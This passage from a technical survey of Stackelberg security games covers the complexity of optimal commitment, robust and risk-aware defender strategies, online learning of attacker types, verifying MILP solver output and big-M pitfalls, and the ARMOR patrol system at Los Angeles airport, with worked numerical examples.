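Letchford and Conitzer worked out in 2010 which features of a game tree make the problem NP-hard, and Letchford gives the proofs in his dissertation. These are the results when the leader can commit at every node without cost:

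| Game | Pure commitment | Mixed commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, everyone sees all moves, no chance moves | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| The same with three or more players | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Two players, several paths can lead to the same node | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Three or more players, several paths can lead to the same node | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Chance moves | NP-hard | NP-hard |
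| Some moves are hidden | NP-hard | NP-hard |

In the easy case for mixed commitment, an algorithm works up from the leaves and records which pairs of payoffs the leader can bring about at each node. At the follower's nodes, the algorithm keeps only the pairs that give him at least what he would get from his other moves if the leader punished him as harshly as possible. In the haulier's game, staying at home gives him 1, which rules out every river outcome, so the service can get at most 1. With n internal nodes and m leaves, the running time grows like nm².

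The proof for chance moves uses the knapsack problem. The follower can take a safe loss of W or enter a lottery that picks one of N items at random. If it picks an item of value p and weight w, he can accept a loss of Nw, which gives the leader Np, or refuse. If he refuses, she gets nothing and chooses whether he loses Nw or nothing. He accepts only the items for which she has committed to punish a refusal. His expected loss is the total weight of those items, and her expected gain is their total value. He enters the lottery only if their total weight is at most W, so she must find the most valuable set of items within that limit.

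Suppose the items have values 6, 4 and 3 and weights 4, 3 and 2, and W is 5. The leader should threaten the follower over the second and third items, which gives her 7. If she threatens him over all three, his expected loss is 9, so he takes the safe loss instead of entering and she gets nothing. Each threat works on its own, but the follower decides only once whether to enter, so the combined expected loss from the threats can't exceed W.

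Security games usually fall in the last row of the table, because the attacker cannot see where all the guards are that day.

### Games without a fixed end

If a patrol can continue indefinitely, the game has no finite tree. A stochastic game models it with a finite set of states, such as the possible positions of a patrol boat. In each state the players act, collect payoffs and move to another state, and later payoffs count for less. A stationary policy sets the probability of each action based only on the current state.

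Vorobeychik and Singh (2012), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games (Corrected Version)*, withdrew their earlier theorem that the leader always has an optimal stationary policy, after Conitzer gave them a counterexample. In its first state, the follower can gain a tiny amount by making the leader lose a very large amount. In the second, the leader can punish the follower without losing anything herself, after which nothing more happens. She should punish him exactly when he has harmed her, but a stationary policy can't depend on what he did in the first state, so he takes the gain. The loss from using a stationary policy can therefore be arbitrarily large. In this example, the leader could avoid the loss by including the follower's last move in the state, but this makes the game larger.

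Even the best stationary policy is hard to compute. The program multiplies the leader's probabilities by the unknown values of future states, and both are continuous variables. Vorobeychik and Singh get an MILP by allowing only a short list of probability levels, with a 0/1 variable for each. They compared it with the exact nonlinear program on 100 random games, using five levels and two actions per player in each state:

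| States | Program | Leader's payoff | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Exact nonlinear | 9.83 | 375 |
| 5 | Approximate MILP | 10.16 | 5.3 |
| 6 | Exact nonlinear | 9.64 | 1,964 |
| 6 | Approximate MILP | 11.26 | 24.9 |

The approximate program did better because the nonlinear solver did not reliably find the optimum. The solver found a feasible solution in only 80% of the games.

Their bound on the error from using fixed levels does not always hold. It fails, for example, if the 2x2 game with rows U and D has a third column, M, that always gives the follower 0.5 and the leader 100. The follower is willing to choose M only if the leader plays each row with probability 1/2. If her probabilities must be multiples of 1/3, the bound implies that she can get at least 67, but the most she can get is 3.33. More levels help only if they allow a strategy near the optimum to which the follower responds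 as he does at the optimum.

### Attacks in two phases

An attacker can also learn about today's guards by making a small attack first. *Two-phase Attacks in Security Games* (Nagórko, Ciosmak and Michalak, 2023) studies a border with four sections and two patrols. A large smuggling group gains 50, 100, 150 or 200 by crossing section 1, 2, 3 or 4 unopposed, and loses the same amount if it meets a patrol. A small group gains or loses a fifth as much. The defender's payoffs are the negatives of these, plus small random noise.

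Against independent groups, the optimal plan is to guard sections 1 and 3 half the time and sections 2 and 4 the other half. A small group that tries section 1 therefore reveals where both patrols are. If it meets a patrol, a large group can safely cross section 4. If it doesn't, the large group can cross section 3, because the model does not allow a second attempt at the same section. The defender loses (200 + 150)/2 = 175 on average.

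| Plan designed for | Payoff against independent groups | Payoff against two-phase attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent groups only | 0.7 | −175 |
| 17% chance of a two-phase attacker | −0.8 | −24.9 |
| Two-phase attackers only | −7.9 | −16.2 |

Planning for even a small chance of a two-phase attack removes most of the danger and lowers the defender's payoff against independent groups by only 1.5. The new plans use all six pairs of sections, so attackers learn much less from a probe.

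The MILP has 0/1 variables for each attacker type's first move and for the second move after each possible outcome. Treating every complete plan as a single move would need far more variables. With seven moves in each phase and seven possible outcomes, there are 7 × 7⁷ plans, or about 5.8 million. On random games, DOBSS with every complete plan listed as a move exceeded the one-minute limit once the defender had three moves and the attacker four. The faster of the two compact programs solved games with seven moves each in about 8 seconds, though these games are far smaller than those for a real border. The faster program is the MILP according to the paper's table captions, but the quadratic version according to its text.

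### Defending a city from drones

*Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) has the largest of these models, which represents a whole city as a network of places. Each attacking drone can make a limited number of strikes before its battery runs out. The defender's drones can see an attacking drone after its first strike and chase it, but the attacker does not know where the defender's drones are.

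Their algorithm, S2D2, first divides the city into neighbourhoods. For each one, it solves a game between one attacking and one defending drone, with one LP for each attack plan it considers. It repeats this for several values of the probability that a defending drone is there at all, because an attacker who expects no defender takes a greedier route. A final program then allocates the defending drones. Here c(v) is the probability that neighbourhood v has a defender, q(v) is 1 if a drone attacks it, and A(v, c) and D(v, c) are the attacker's and defender's payoffs from the smaller games:

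> maximise Σ q(v) D(v, c(v))
>
> subject to θ q(v) ≤ A(v, c(v)) ≤ θ (1 − q(v)) + A(v, 0) q(v) for every neighbourhood v,
>
> with Σ q(v) equal to the number of attacking drones and Σ c(v) to the number of defending drones

The threshold θ ensures that the attacker chooses the best neighbourhoods for him, because every neighbourhood he attacks must give him a payoff of at least θ and every other neighbourhood at most θ. S2D2 approximates the payoff curves with straight segments, which turns the program into an MILP.

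Mutzari and colleagues prove that the result is close to a strong Stackelberg equilibrium under certain conditions. Drones must not have enough battery to reach valuable targets in another neighbourhood, and there must be more than four times as many neighbourhoods as either side has drones. The strictest condition is that one defending drone must reduce the attacker's gain in its neighbourhood by more than 99%, even with only five neighbourhoods.

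Few real cities are likely to meet these conditions, so the experiments matter more than the proof. They covered 80 cities with about 2,200 to 277,000 places each, and S2D2 gave the defender better results than greedy heuristics based on earlier work. Exact methods cannot handle cities of this size, so these comparisons do not show how far S2D2's plans are from optimal.

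## Attackers who do not respond as the model assumes

In the three-target game, the optimal coverage of (0.625, 0.375, 0) leaves the attacker indifferent between targets 1 and 2. The defender loses 1.5 if the attacker breaks the tie in her favour, as the strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) requires, but 5 if he does not.

The defender can break this tie with little added loss. If she moves 0.01 of coverage from target 1 to target 2, the attacker gets 3.85 from target 1 and 3.69 from target 2, so he strictly prefers target 1. Her loss rises only to 1.54. Each further 0.01 she moves widens the gap between his payoffs by another 0.16 and adds 0.04 to her loss.

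Von Stengel and Zamir proved that in generic games, this repair lets the leader get arbitrarily close to her SSE payoff even if the follower breaks every tie against her. It works whenever she has a strategy that makes him strictly prefer the response she wants, because mixing a little of that strategy into her SSE strategy makes his preference strict.

### When no small change breaks the tie

Security games are often not generic. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan et al., 2019) shows that constraints on guard assignments can prevent the defender from steering an indifferent attacker to the target she prefers by slightly changing her strategy.

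Suppose one guard can either patrol a hall that contains targets 1 and 2, or stand at target 3. The attacker gets 4 from any unguarded target and 0 from a guarded one. The defender loses 1, 10 or 2 if target 1, 2 or 3 is attacked while unguarded, and nothing if it is guarded. In the SSE, the guard patrols the hall half the time, the attacker chooses target 1, and the defender loses 0.5 on average. But targets 1 and 2 always have the same coverage and are worth the same to the attacker, so no plan can make him strictly prefer target 1 to target 2. If he chooses target 2, she loses 5. She would do better to have the guard patrol the hall 51% of the time, because he would then attack target 3 and she would lose 1.02.

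The same thing can happen without schedules. If target 3 in the three-target game were worth exactly 3.75 to the attacker, he would attack it in the SSE, and the defender would lose only 1. But she has no coverage to remove from target 3 and no guard time left to make the other two targets less attractive.

Guo and colleagues propose a different solution, the inducible Stackelberg equilibrium, which counts only outcomes that the defender can bring about by changing her strategy slightly. They prove that it always exists and gives her the highest guaranteed payoff, while an SSE can guarantee her far less. Computing it reduces in polynomial time to computing an SSE, so existing solvers can still be used.

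With one attacker type, the defender can test a target t by solving one extra LP. The LP maximises a margin v over all coverage c she can implement, subject to A(c, t) ≥ A(c, j) + v for every other target j. If the largest v is positive, a small change of strategy can make the attacker strictly prefer t. If not, she should not rely on his choosing t. In the hall example, the largest margin is 4 for target 3 and 0 for targets 1 and 2.

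### Pure or unstable

Even where the repair works, a small misjudgement by the follower can still hurt the leader, and *Pure or Unstable* proves that this is typical. The paper defines an SSE as unstable if the follower has another best response that gives the leader less. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn from any continuous distribution, then with probability 1 her optimal commitment is either pure, or mixed and unstable. If the follower's payoffs are random too, a pure optimum is stable, because no row gives him the same payoff twice.

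The proof uses the fact that a unique mixed optimum leaves the follower indifferent between at least two columns. The follower's payoffs allow only finitely many such points. At each one, the leader's payoffs from the tied columns are weighted sums of different random numbers, so they are equal with probability zero.

The difference between them is also rarely tiny. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −W and W, the probability that her optimum is mixed and the difference is at most Δ is at most a constant times Δ/W. In the three-target game, the difference is 3.5.

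The theorem does not apply directly to security games. It assumes that every cell of the payoff table can vary freely, but in a security game each column contains only two different defender payoffs. Random tables have this pattern with probability zero. The paper's result that the optimal commitment is unique also fails, because many ways of randomizing over guard assignments give the same coverage.

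However, instability also occurs in the simplest security games, where guards are interchangeable and each covers one target. In these games, ORIGAMI finds the optimal coverage from the attacker's payoffs alone. If the defender's payoffs for guarded and unguarded targets are then drawn at random, any two targets in the attack set give her different expected payoffs with probability 1, so the coverage is unstable whenever the attack set contains more than one target.

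Real payoffs are not random draws. An analyst who scores 50 targets from 1 to 10 will give many of them the same score. Ties are harmless between identical targets and in zero-sum games. The defender can check how much a tie could hurt her by calculating her payoff from an attack on each target in the attack set.

### Attackers who settle for almost the best

COBRA, a mixed-integer program that James Pita, Manish Jain and colleagues published in 2010, protects the leader against followers who choose a response that is nearly the best. It also allows for biased observation. Pita and colleagues assume that a person who has seen little of the leader's behaviour leans towards believing that all her actions are equally likely. If she has m rows and plays x, the follower perceives

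> x′(i) = (1 − α) x(i) + α/m

where α is 0 for perfect observation and 1 for none. With one follower type, the program maximises the leader's payoff d subject to these constraints for every column j:

> 0 ≤ a − C(x′, j) ≤ (1 − q(j)) M
>
> ε (1 − h(j)) ≤ a − C(x′, j) ≤ ε + (1 − h(j)) M
>
> d ≤ R(x, j) + (1 − h(j)) M

The variables q(j) and h(j) are 0 or 1, and exactly one q(j) is 1. The first line comes from DOBSS and sets a equal to the follower's best perceived payoff. The second line forces h(j) to be 1 for every column that he thinks is worth within ε of the best. The third line keeps d at or below the leader's worst payoff over those columns, calculated from her true strategy.

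Pita and colleagues tested COBRA on 218 people, who played 2,960 games as attackers in settings modelled on Los Angeles airport. Players saw different amounts of the defender's behaviour before they chose. The version with both features earned the defender significantly more than earlier methods. This is good evidence that people depart from exact best responses, although volunteers in a computer game may behave differently from people planning a real attack.

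The two parameters have very different effects in the three-target game. With α = 0, the defender's loss is 1.5 + ε/4 for ε up to 4.67. At ε = 0.8, her best coverage is (0.575, 0.425, 0), which gives a loss of 1.70 and makes target 2 worth 0.8 less to the attacker than target 1. As ε grows, her best coverage moves steadily towards the zero-sum coverage of (1/3, 2/3, 0), which it reaches at ε = 4.67 with a loss of 2.67. Larger values of ε do not increase her loss further.

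Using the parameter α is riskier. With α = 0.25 and ε = 0, the defender assumes that the attacker underestimates the coverage of target 1, so she can raise that coverage to 0.68 and still expect him to attack there. Her loss falls to 1.28 if he has this bias, but if he sees the true probabilities, he attacks target 2 and she loses 5.44.

A positive ε also protects her from errors in her estimates of his payoffs. If each expected payoff is wrong by at most 0.4, his true best response is within 0.8 of the best one in her model. Suppose target 2 is really worth 6.5 to him instead of 6. She then loses 5 with the optimal commitment, 4.92 with the plan that moved only 0.01 of coverage, and still 1.70 with the plan for ε = 0.8.

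### The price of robustness

With α = 0, COBRA computes a robust Stackelberg equilibrium, as defined in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2025). The leader maximises her payoff assuming that the follower chooses the response worst for her among those with a payoff less than δ below the follower's best. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* proves that such an equilibrium always exists when δ is positive.

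This equilibrium is much harder to compute than an SSE, even with a single follower type. To find it with an LP, the leader would have to know which columns will be nearly optimal for the follower, and 100 columns have about 10³⁰ subsets. Gan and colleagues proved that unless P = NP, no algorithm can approximate the equilibrium in time polynomial in both the size of the game and the inverse of the permitted error. They also gave an approximation algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential.

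Security games in which each guard covers one target avoid this difficulty. The defender can choose a payoff d to aim for and a target t to be the attacker's best response. She gives t just enough coverage to raise her own payoff there to d, which fixes the attacker's best payoff a. Every other target must then be worth either at most a − δ to him, or at most a to him and at least d to her. For each one, she picks the option that requires less coverage, then adds up the coverage.

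With δ = 0.8 and d = −1.7 in the three-target game, target 1 needs coverage of 0.575, so a is 4.25. Target 2 needs coverage of 0.425 to reduce its value to the attacker to 3.45, or 0.7875 to limit the defender's loss there to 1.7, so the defender chooses the smaller amount. The total coverage is exactly one guard. Trying every t and searching over d by bisection gives the robust plan without integer variables. This method needs the same payoff assumptions as ORIGAMI.

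### Attackers who choose better targets more often

Quantal response is a model in which a person can choose any action but is more likely to choose a better one. The attacker attacks target j with probability proportional to e^(λA(c, j)). At λ = 0 he picks a target at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to a best response.

The defender's expected payoff is now a ratio of two sums of exponentials, which an LP cannot handle. PASAQ, which Yang, Ordóñez and Tambe published in 2012, first turns the problem into a series of yes-or-no questions. She can get a payoff of at least r exactly when some coverage satisfies

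> Σ [D(c, j) − r] e^(λA(c, j)) ≥ 0, summing over all targets j

Repeated halving then finds the largest such r. Each term of the sum depends on the coverage of only one target, so PASAQ replaces each term's curve with K straight segments. The coverage is divided among the segments:

> c(j) = Σ s(j, k), summing over k, with 0 ≤ s(j, k) ≤ 1/K
>
> z(j, k)/K ≤ s(j, k) and s(j, k + 1) ≤ z(j, k)

The 0/1 variable z(j, k) can be 1 only if segment k is full, and segment k + 1 can be used only if z(j, k) is 1, so the segments fill in order. Unlike DOBSS, the program uses integer variables only to describe the shape of a curve and needs no big-M constraints.

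Yang and colleagues proved a bound on the error from using straight segments. The Coast Guard's patrol system for Boston used PASAQ. The defender still has to estimate λ from data on past choices, and the value of λ depends on the units of the payoffs.

The three-target game shows how much the choice of model matters. The table gives the defender's loss under five plans:

| Coverage | Ties in her favour | Ties against her | Worst response that costs him less than 0.8 | Quantal response, λ = 1 |
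|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.625, 0.375, 0) | 1.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 3.07 |
| (0.615, 0.385, 0) | 1.54 | 1.54 | 4.92 | 2.93 |
| (0.575, 0.425, 0) | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 2.49 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.19 |
| (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.65 |

Moving 0.01 of coverage solves the problem of ties but gives little protection against the attacker's mistakes. Splitting coverage evenly between the first two targets is almost optimal against quantal response with λ = 1. Compared with the SSE, it gives the defender 0.5 less if the attacker is perfectly rational and breaks ties in her favour, and 0.88 more if he follows the quantal response model.

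### Attackers who dislike risk

An attacker can also be consistent and careful without maximising his expected payoff. *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games* (Qian, Haskell and Tambe, 2015) cites research that found terrorist groups to be risk-averse, perhaps because their resources are limited. The paper's example has one guard and two targets. Each cell gives the payoff if the target is guarded, followed by the payoff if it is not.

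| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | 1, x | 1, −1 |
| Attacker | −1, 1 | −1, 2 |

The SSE coverage is (0.4, 0.6), which gives the attacker an expected payoff of 0.2 from either target. If x is −100, the defender wants him to attack target 2, which gives her 0.2. But a risk-averse attacker prefers the smaller, more likely gain at target 1, which gives her −59.6. Her loss grows without bound as x decreases.

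Qian and colleagues compare this with always guarding target 1, which gives the defender −1. Splitting coverage evenly does better, because it gives her 0 for any value of x, only 0.2 less than her predicted SSE payoff. The attacker then faces the same risk of failure at both targets, and success is worth more to him at target 2, so he chooses it whatever his attitude to risk.

One approach is to find the plan with the best worst case over all risk-averse attackers. Such an attacker transforms his payoffs with an increasing, concave function before averaging them, and the defender does not know which function he uses. Putting a separate interval around each payoff would be too pessimistic because it ignores that the same function transforms all of them. Suppose target 1 offers him a gain of 1 or a loss of 2, target 2 offers a gain of 2 or a loss of 1, and both have coverage of 0.5. Target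 2 is better under every increasing function, but a model with separate intervals could treat both targets as possible choices.

Qian and colleagues' first program multiplies coverage by the unknown transformed payoffs, so it is nonlinear. A nonlinear solver took about a minute with two targets and 15 minutes with three, and found only local optima. Their algorithm BeRRA instead fixes a payoff for the defender, finds the smallest number of guards that can guarantee it, and adjusts the payoff by binary search. This requires solving only a series of linear feasibility problems and comes as close to the global optimum as the user wants. They also proved that the defender can ignore risk attitudes in zero-sum games.

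### Payoffs that depend on chance

Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, studies games in which the payoffs are still random when both players choose. For example, neither rangers nor poachers know where the elephants will be tomorrow. Both players know the probabilities, so this is different from a defender who does not know the attacker's preferences. Each player judges a random payoff X by a convex risk measure, such as the entropic utility:

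> −(1/θ) log E[e^(−θX)]

E stands for the expected value, and a larger θ gives more weight to bad outcomes.

With such preferences, the follower may strictly prefer to randomise. Suppose the elephants are equally likely to be at either of two places, and a poacher gets 1 at the right place and 0 at the wrong one. With θ = 1, choosing a single place has a utility of 0.38, while splitting his effort evenly gives him 0.5 wherever the elephants are. The model averages over the follower's own lottery before it applies the risk measure. This assumption suits a poacher with many snares better than an attacker who strikes once.

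The per-action LPs and DOBSS don't work here because they rely on the follower having a pure best response. The problem is also harder. Sinha proved, by a reduction from maximum cut, that with one follower it is NP-hard even to find a commitment within a certain fixed distance of the optimum.

Sinha, however, gives two conditions under which the follower has exactly one best response to every commitment, so it makes no difference whether he breaks ties for or against the leader. This response also changes continuously with the commitment. The first condition is that the utility of an average of two random payoffs is strictly higher than the average of their utilities, unless the payoffs differ by a constant. Entropic utility meets this condition. The second is that no two different mixtures of the follower's tied actions give him the same payoff in every state of the world. Some popular risk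 measures, including conditional value at risk, fail the first condition, and the optimal outcome may then be impossible to induce.

For entropic utility, Sinha writes the problem as a mixed-integer nonlinear program with big-M constraints and also gives a gradient method. In tests on games with 40 to 400 targets and half as many guards, the gradient method finished much earlier on small and medium games, but both methods reached the one-hour limit on the largest. The two methods found plans of similar quality, although the gradient method guarantees a near-optimal plan only if one of its runs reaches a global optimum.

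Sinha also used 1,592 elephant locations from Lobéké National Park in Cameroon to build a ten-target game. More risk-averse poachers spread their attacks over more targets, and the best defence moved coverage towards the places where elephants appeared most often. On later elephant data, accounting for risk helped most when each patrol covered one target, and the gain was close to zero when patrols could visit several.

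### Learning how often each attacker appears

DOBSS also needs the probability of each attacker type. A defender without these probabilities could count the types she has met and each day solve DOBSS with the observed frequencies, but an adversary who understands this method can exploit it.

In the two-type game from the section on DOBSS, the leader always plays U when the frequency of type 1 is below 5/8 and plays an even mix when it is above 5/8. Always playing U earns her 2 against type 1 and 4 against type 2, while the even mix earns her 3.5 and 1.5. An adversary can send type 1 whenever she plans U and type 2 whenever she plans the even mix. The frequency then stays near 5/8, and she earns about 1.81 per round on average, although she would have earned 2.75 by keeping to either plan throughout.

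Random noise removes this weakness. If the defender chose between the two plans by tossing a coin each round, she would expect a payoff of 2.75 against either type. Chen and colleagues add a random number to each type's observed frequency before they solve DOBSS. In round t, this number is uniform between 0 and 1/(δ√t), where the parameter δ controls the size of the noise, so the noise shrinks as she gathers data.

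Regret measures the defender's performance as the difference between the total payoff of the best fixed strategy in hindsight and the total payoff the defender earned. The expected regret grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, whatever sequence of attacker types appears, so the average regret per round falls towards zero. With six types and payoffs between −1 and 1, the bound on average regret is about 0.14 per round after 10,000 rounds.

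The defender must know each type's payoffs and learn the type after every round. Each attacker must also know the new probabilities as soon as she changes them, which is hard to reconcile with an attacker who needs weeks of surveillance. With equal numbers of targets and types, computing time limited the problem in practice to about 45 of each, which took roughly 600 seconds.

*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* extends the approach to several attackers per round who each hit a varying number of targets. For an attacker who hits l targets, the MILP has a 0/1 variable h(j) for each target and a threshold τ:

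> Σ h(j) = l
>
> τ − (1 − h(j)) M ≤ A(c, j) ≤ τ + h(j) M for every target j

Every chosen target must be worth at least τ to the attacker and every other target at most τ, so he picks his l best targets.

The paper also covers a defender who sees only how many attacks each target received, not who made them. Her expected regret still grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, and the paper proves that no algorithm can achieve slower growth. But this second algorithm keeps a weight for every strategy in a finite list of candidates, and the paper's bound on the length of that list is about 5 × 10¹⁵ for ten targets and five types. The experiment with this algorithm used only two targets and two types.

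### Attackers who cannot watch

An attacker who cannot observe the defender has to predict her strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues showed that the defender can still use her SSE strategy if guards can cover any subset of the targets in a schedule, there is only one attacker type, and the attacker attacks only one target.

The proof compares the game with a zero-sum game in which the defender's payoffs are the negatives of the attacker's. Every Nash equilibrium of one game becomes an equilibrium of the other when each target's attack probability is multiplied by the ratio of the defender's gain from a guard there to the attacker's loss, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. The defender's strategy stays the same, so her Nash strategies are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best payoff. If guards can skip targets, every SSE strategy also minimises that payoff.

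The defender's payoff can be very different in the Stackelberg and Nash equilibria even when her strategy is the same. In the three-target game, the coverage (0.625, 0.375, 0) is also her only Nash strategy. But in the Nash equilibrium the attacker hits target 1 with probability 2/3 and target 2 with probability 1/3, which makes her indifferent about where to put the guard. Her expected loss is then 2.67, compared with 1.5 in the Stackelberg equilibrium. To predict her losses, she therefore has to know whether the attacker observes her strategy before choosing a target.

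Air marshals do not meet the condition on subsets, because they have to fly complete tours. A marshal could in principle travel as an ordinary passenger on one leg, but the attacker would have to believe that he would not intervene. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one guard who can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
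| Defender, guarded / unguarded | 10 / 9 | −2 / −3 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Attacker, guarded / unguarded | 2 / 5 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

In the SSE, the guard covers each pair half the time, the attacker hits target 1, and the defender gets 9.5. In the Nash equilibrium, the guard always covers the first pair, the attacker hits target 2, and the defender gets −2.

The defender loses much more by wrongly assuming that the attacker cannot watch her than by wrongly assuming that he can. If she plays the SSE strategy and the attacker, unable to watch, hits target 2 anyway, she gets −2.5 and loses only 0.5 by her mistake. If she plays the Nash strategy against an attacker who is watching, she gives up 11.5. The SSE strategy is therefore the better choice if she thinks the chance that he is watching is more than about 4%.

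The two strategies can also differ when the attacker hits several targets at once. Suppose one guard protects three targets against two simultaneous attacks:

| | Target 1 | Targets 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender, guarded / unguarded | −10 / −11 | 0 / −3 |
| Attacker, guarded / unguarded | 1 / 3 | 0 / 2 |

An attack on target 1 does the defender great harm, and a guard barely reduces it. If the attacker observes her coverage, she covers target 1 two thirds of the time to deter him, so he attacks the other two targets and she loses 5. Coverage cannot deter an attacker who doesn't observe it. In the only Nash equilibrium of that case, she leaves target 1 unguarded, he always attacks it and one other target, and she loses 12.5.

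To see how often the strategies differ, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. They computed an SSE with DOBSS, then used an LP to search for attack probabilities that would make the defender's strategy part of a Nash equilibrium. With one attack and schedules of two or three targets, the search failed in fewer than 6% of games, and the failures disappeared as the number of schedules grew. With two or three attacks, the search failed often in most settings.

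Korzhyk and colleagues also propose a model for cases where the defender's Stackelberg and Nash strategies differ. The defender commits to a mixed strategy, and the attacker observes it with a known probability. A strategy that is optimal under both the Stackelberg and Nash models is also an equilibrium strategy in this model, whatever the probability. If no such strategy exists, the defender's best strategy may differ from those in both models. The game tree is infinite because the defender can choose any mixed strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues suggest restricting her to a finite set of mixed strategies and using a standard solver, but they expect this to work only for small games.

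## Checking a solution and putting it to use

A solver can report a wrong plan as optimal because of a mistake in the program, a mistyped payoff or a rounding error. Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, because once the defender's strategy is fixed, finding the attacker's best response only requires choosing the option with the highest expected payoff.

### A checking procedure

The check should use the original payoffs and separate code, and take nothing from the solver except the plan and the results it reports.

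1. Work out how often each target has a guard under the returned lottery, then the attacker's expected payoff from every target. If guards follow schedules, count from whole assignments, because the program's own coverage figures may be impossible to carry out.
2. Confirm that no target gives the attacker more than the one he attacks in the reported solution. Allow for a small rounding error, because an optimal plan often leaves him indifferent between targets.
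3. Compute the defender's payoff from an attack on that target and compare it with the solver's objective value.
4. On small games, solve the per-action LPs and compare the optimal values.
5. Read the optimality gap, the difference between the best plan found and the solver's upper bound.

With several attacker types, steps 2 and 3 apply to each type, and the defender's payoff is the average weighted by the type probabilities.

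In the game with one guard and three targets, the coverage (0.625, 0.375, 0) gives the attacker expected payoffs of 3.75, 3.75 and 2 at the three targets. Target 1 is therefore a best response. An attack there gives the defender −4 × 0.375 = −1.5, which should match the objective value.

Recomputing the payoffs shows whether a plan achieves the value the solver reports, but not whether a better plan exists. In the two-type game, setting M to 0.5 led to a valid plan worth 2.35, which would pass the first three steps. Only the comparison with the per-action LPs, which find a plan worth 2.9, would expose the error. That comparison won't catch a wrong payoff if both programs read it from the same file, so the tests should include games solved by hand.

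It is safer to judge the gap in payoff units than as a fraction. Gurobi's *MIPGap* expresses it as a fraction of the value of the best plan found, and by default the solver stops when this fraction falls below 0.0001. For a plan worth −1.5, that allows an error of at most 0.00015. If the user adds 1,000 to all the defender's payoffs to make them positive, the same plan is worth 998.5 and the permitted error rises to about 0.1. Even a gap of zero shows only that the solver has solved the program it received, which may describe the wrong game.

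### When M is too large

Besides loosening the relaxation's bounds, a very large M can make the solver accept a plan that breaks the rules of the game. Solvers work with rounded numbers, so they treat a variable as whole if it is close enough to a whole number. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives a default tolerance of 0.00001. A 0/1 variable of 0.99999 therefore counts as 1. In the constraint

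> 0 ≤ a − A(c, j) ≤ (1 − q(j)) M

the right-hand side should then be zero, but with M = 1,000,000 it is 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10. The attacker could "choose" a target worth 10 less to him than his best one.

A slack of 10 is enough to make the solution to the three-target game wrong, because no payoff in that game is larger than 10. Suppose ERASER uses this M and the solver sets q(1) to 0.99999. The solution can then keep the guard at target 1 all the time and still list target 1 as the attacker's choice, although he would get 6 from target 2 and nothing from target 1. The constraint on the defender's payoff has the same slack, so the solver can report a payoff of 10 for her, when he would actually attack target 2 and she would get −8.

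A solver does not deliberately look for such solutions, so the error may appear with one version or setting and vanish with another. There are several warning signs:

- the defender's reported payoff is higher than any payoff in the table
- the recomputed payoffs disagree with the solver's
- the raw output contains values such as 0.99999
- the log warns of a large range of coefficients
- the answer changes when the user lowers M to another safe value

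The best fix is usually to use the smallest valid M. In this game, M = 10 is large enough for every constraint and limits the error to 0.0001. Rescaling the payoffs helps only if M shrinks with them. Dividing every payoff by 100 while leaving M at 1,000,000 would make the error a hundred times larger relative to the payoffs. Sensible units still matter because the solver's other tolerances are absolute. Gurobi recommends coefficients between 0.001 and 1,000,000.

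Tightening the tolerance is less effective. Gurobi's *IntFeasTol* allows values down to 10⁻⁹, which would reduce the error with M = 1,000,000 to 0.001. But Gurobi warns that very tight tolerances can greatly increase running time, and suggests the *IntegralityFocus* setting as a better alternative.

An indicator constraint removes M from the model. The user writes "if q(j) = 1, then a = A(c, j)", and the solver enforces the equation only when the condition holds. Indicator constraints can be slower, and AIMMS's *Indicator Constraints* advises against them when the big-M version works without trouble. The user can also choose a program without M, such as MIP-p-S or, for one attacker type, the separate LPs.

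The user may be able to repair a suspect solution by rounding the 0/1 variables, fixing each attacker type's response and solving the remaining LP, which needs no M. In the example, fixing the attack on target 1 gives the correct value of −1.5. If the LP has no solution, the defender cannot induce the reported responses. Otherwise, the repaired plan is valid, but it may not be optimal, because the solver may have chosen the wrong responses.

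### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) began scheduling checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles International Airport in August 2007, and patrols with bomb-sniffing dogs in the terminals that November. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes how the payoffs for checkpoints depend on the attacker's capabilities, the damage he could do by using a given road, and the chance that a checkpoint there catches him, which is lower in heavy traffic.

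The police could not ask attackers for their payoffs, so security experts estimated them. The experts supplied confidential formulas that convert conditions such as passenger numbers into payoffs (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010, *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*). ARMOR stores the results for many combinations of conditions, so officers do not have to enter payoffs each time they need a schedule.

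The experts also had to estimate how likely each type of attacker was. In a test with two types, Pita and colleagues found that the best checkpoint probabilities hardly changed as one type's probability went from 0.1 to 0.9. A poor estimate would therefore have done little harm in that game, but the plan can change abruptly in others, such as the two-type game in the section on DOBSS.

ARMOR solves a separate game for each time slot. The largest, a dog-patrol game, took DOBSS about 80 seconds to solve. It had four attacker types, each of which could attack one of seven terminals or do nothing. The multiple-LP method could solve the game within 20 minutes only with at most two attacker types.

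The software then draws an assignment. Pita and colleagues give an example with two checkpoints and three roads, A, B and C, of which C matters least. The optimal lottery might give A and B a probability of 0.7, A and C 0.15, and B and C 0.15. ARMOR draws one of these pairs for the time slot and shows it to an officer in a spreadsheet.

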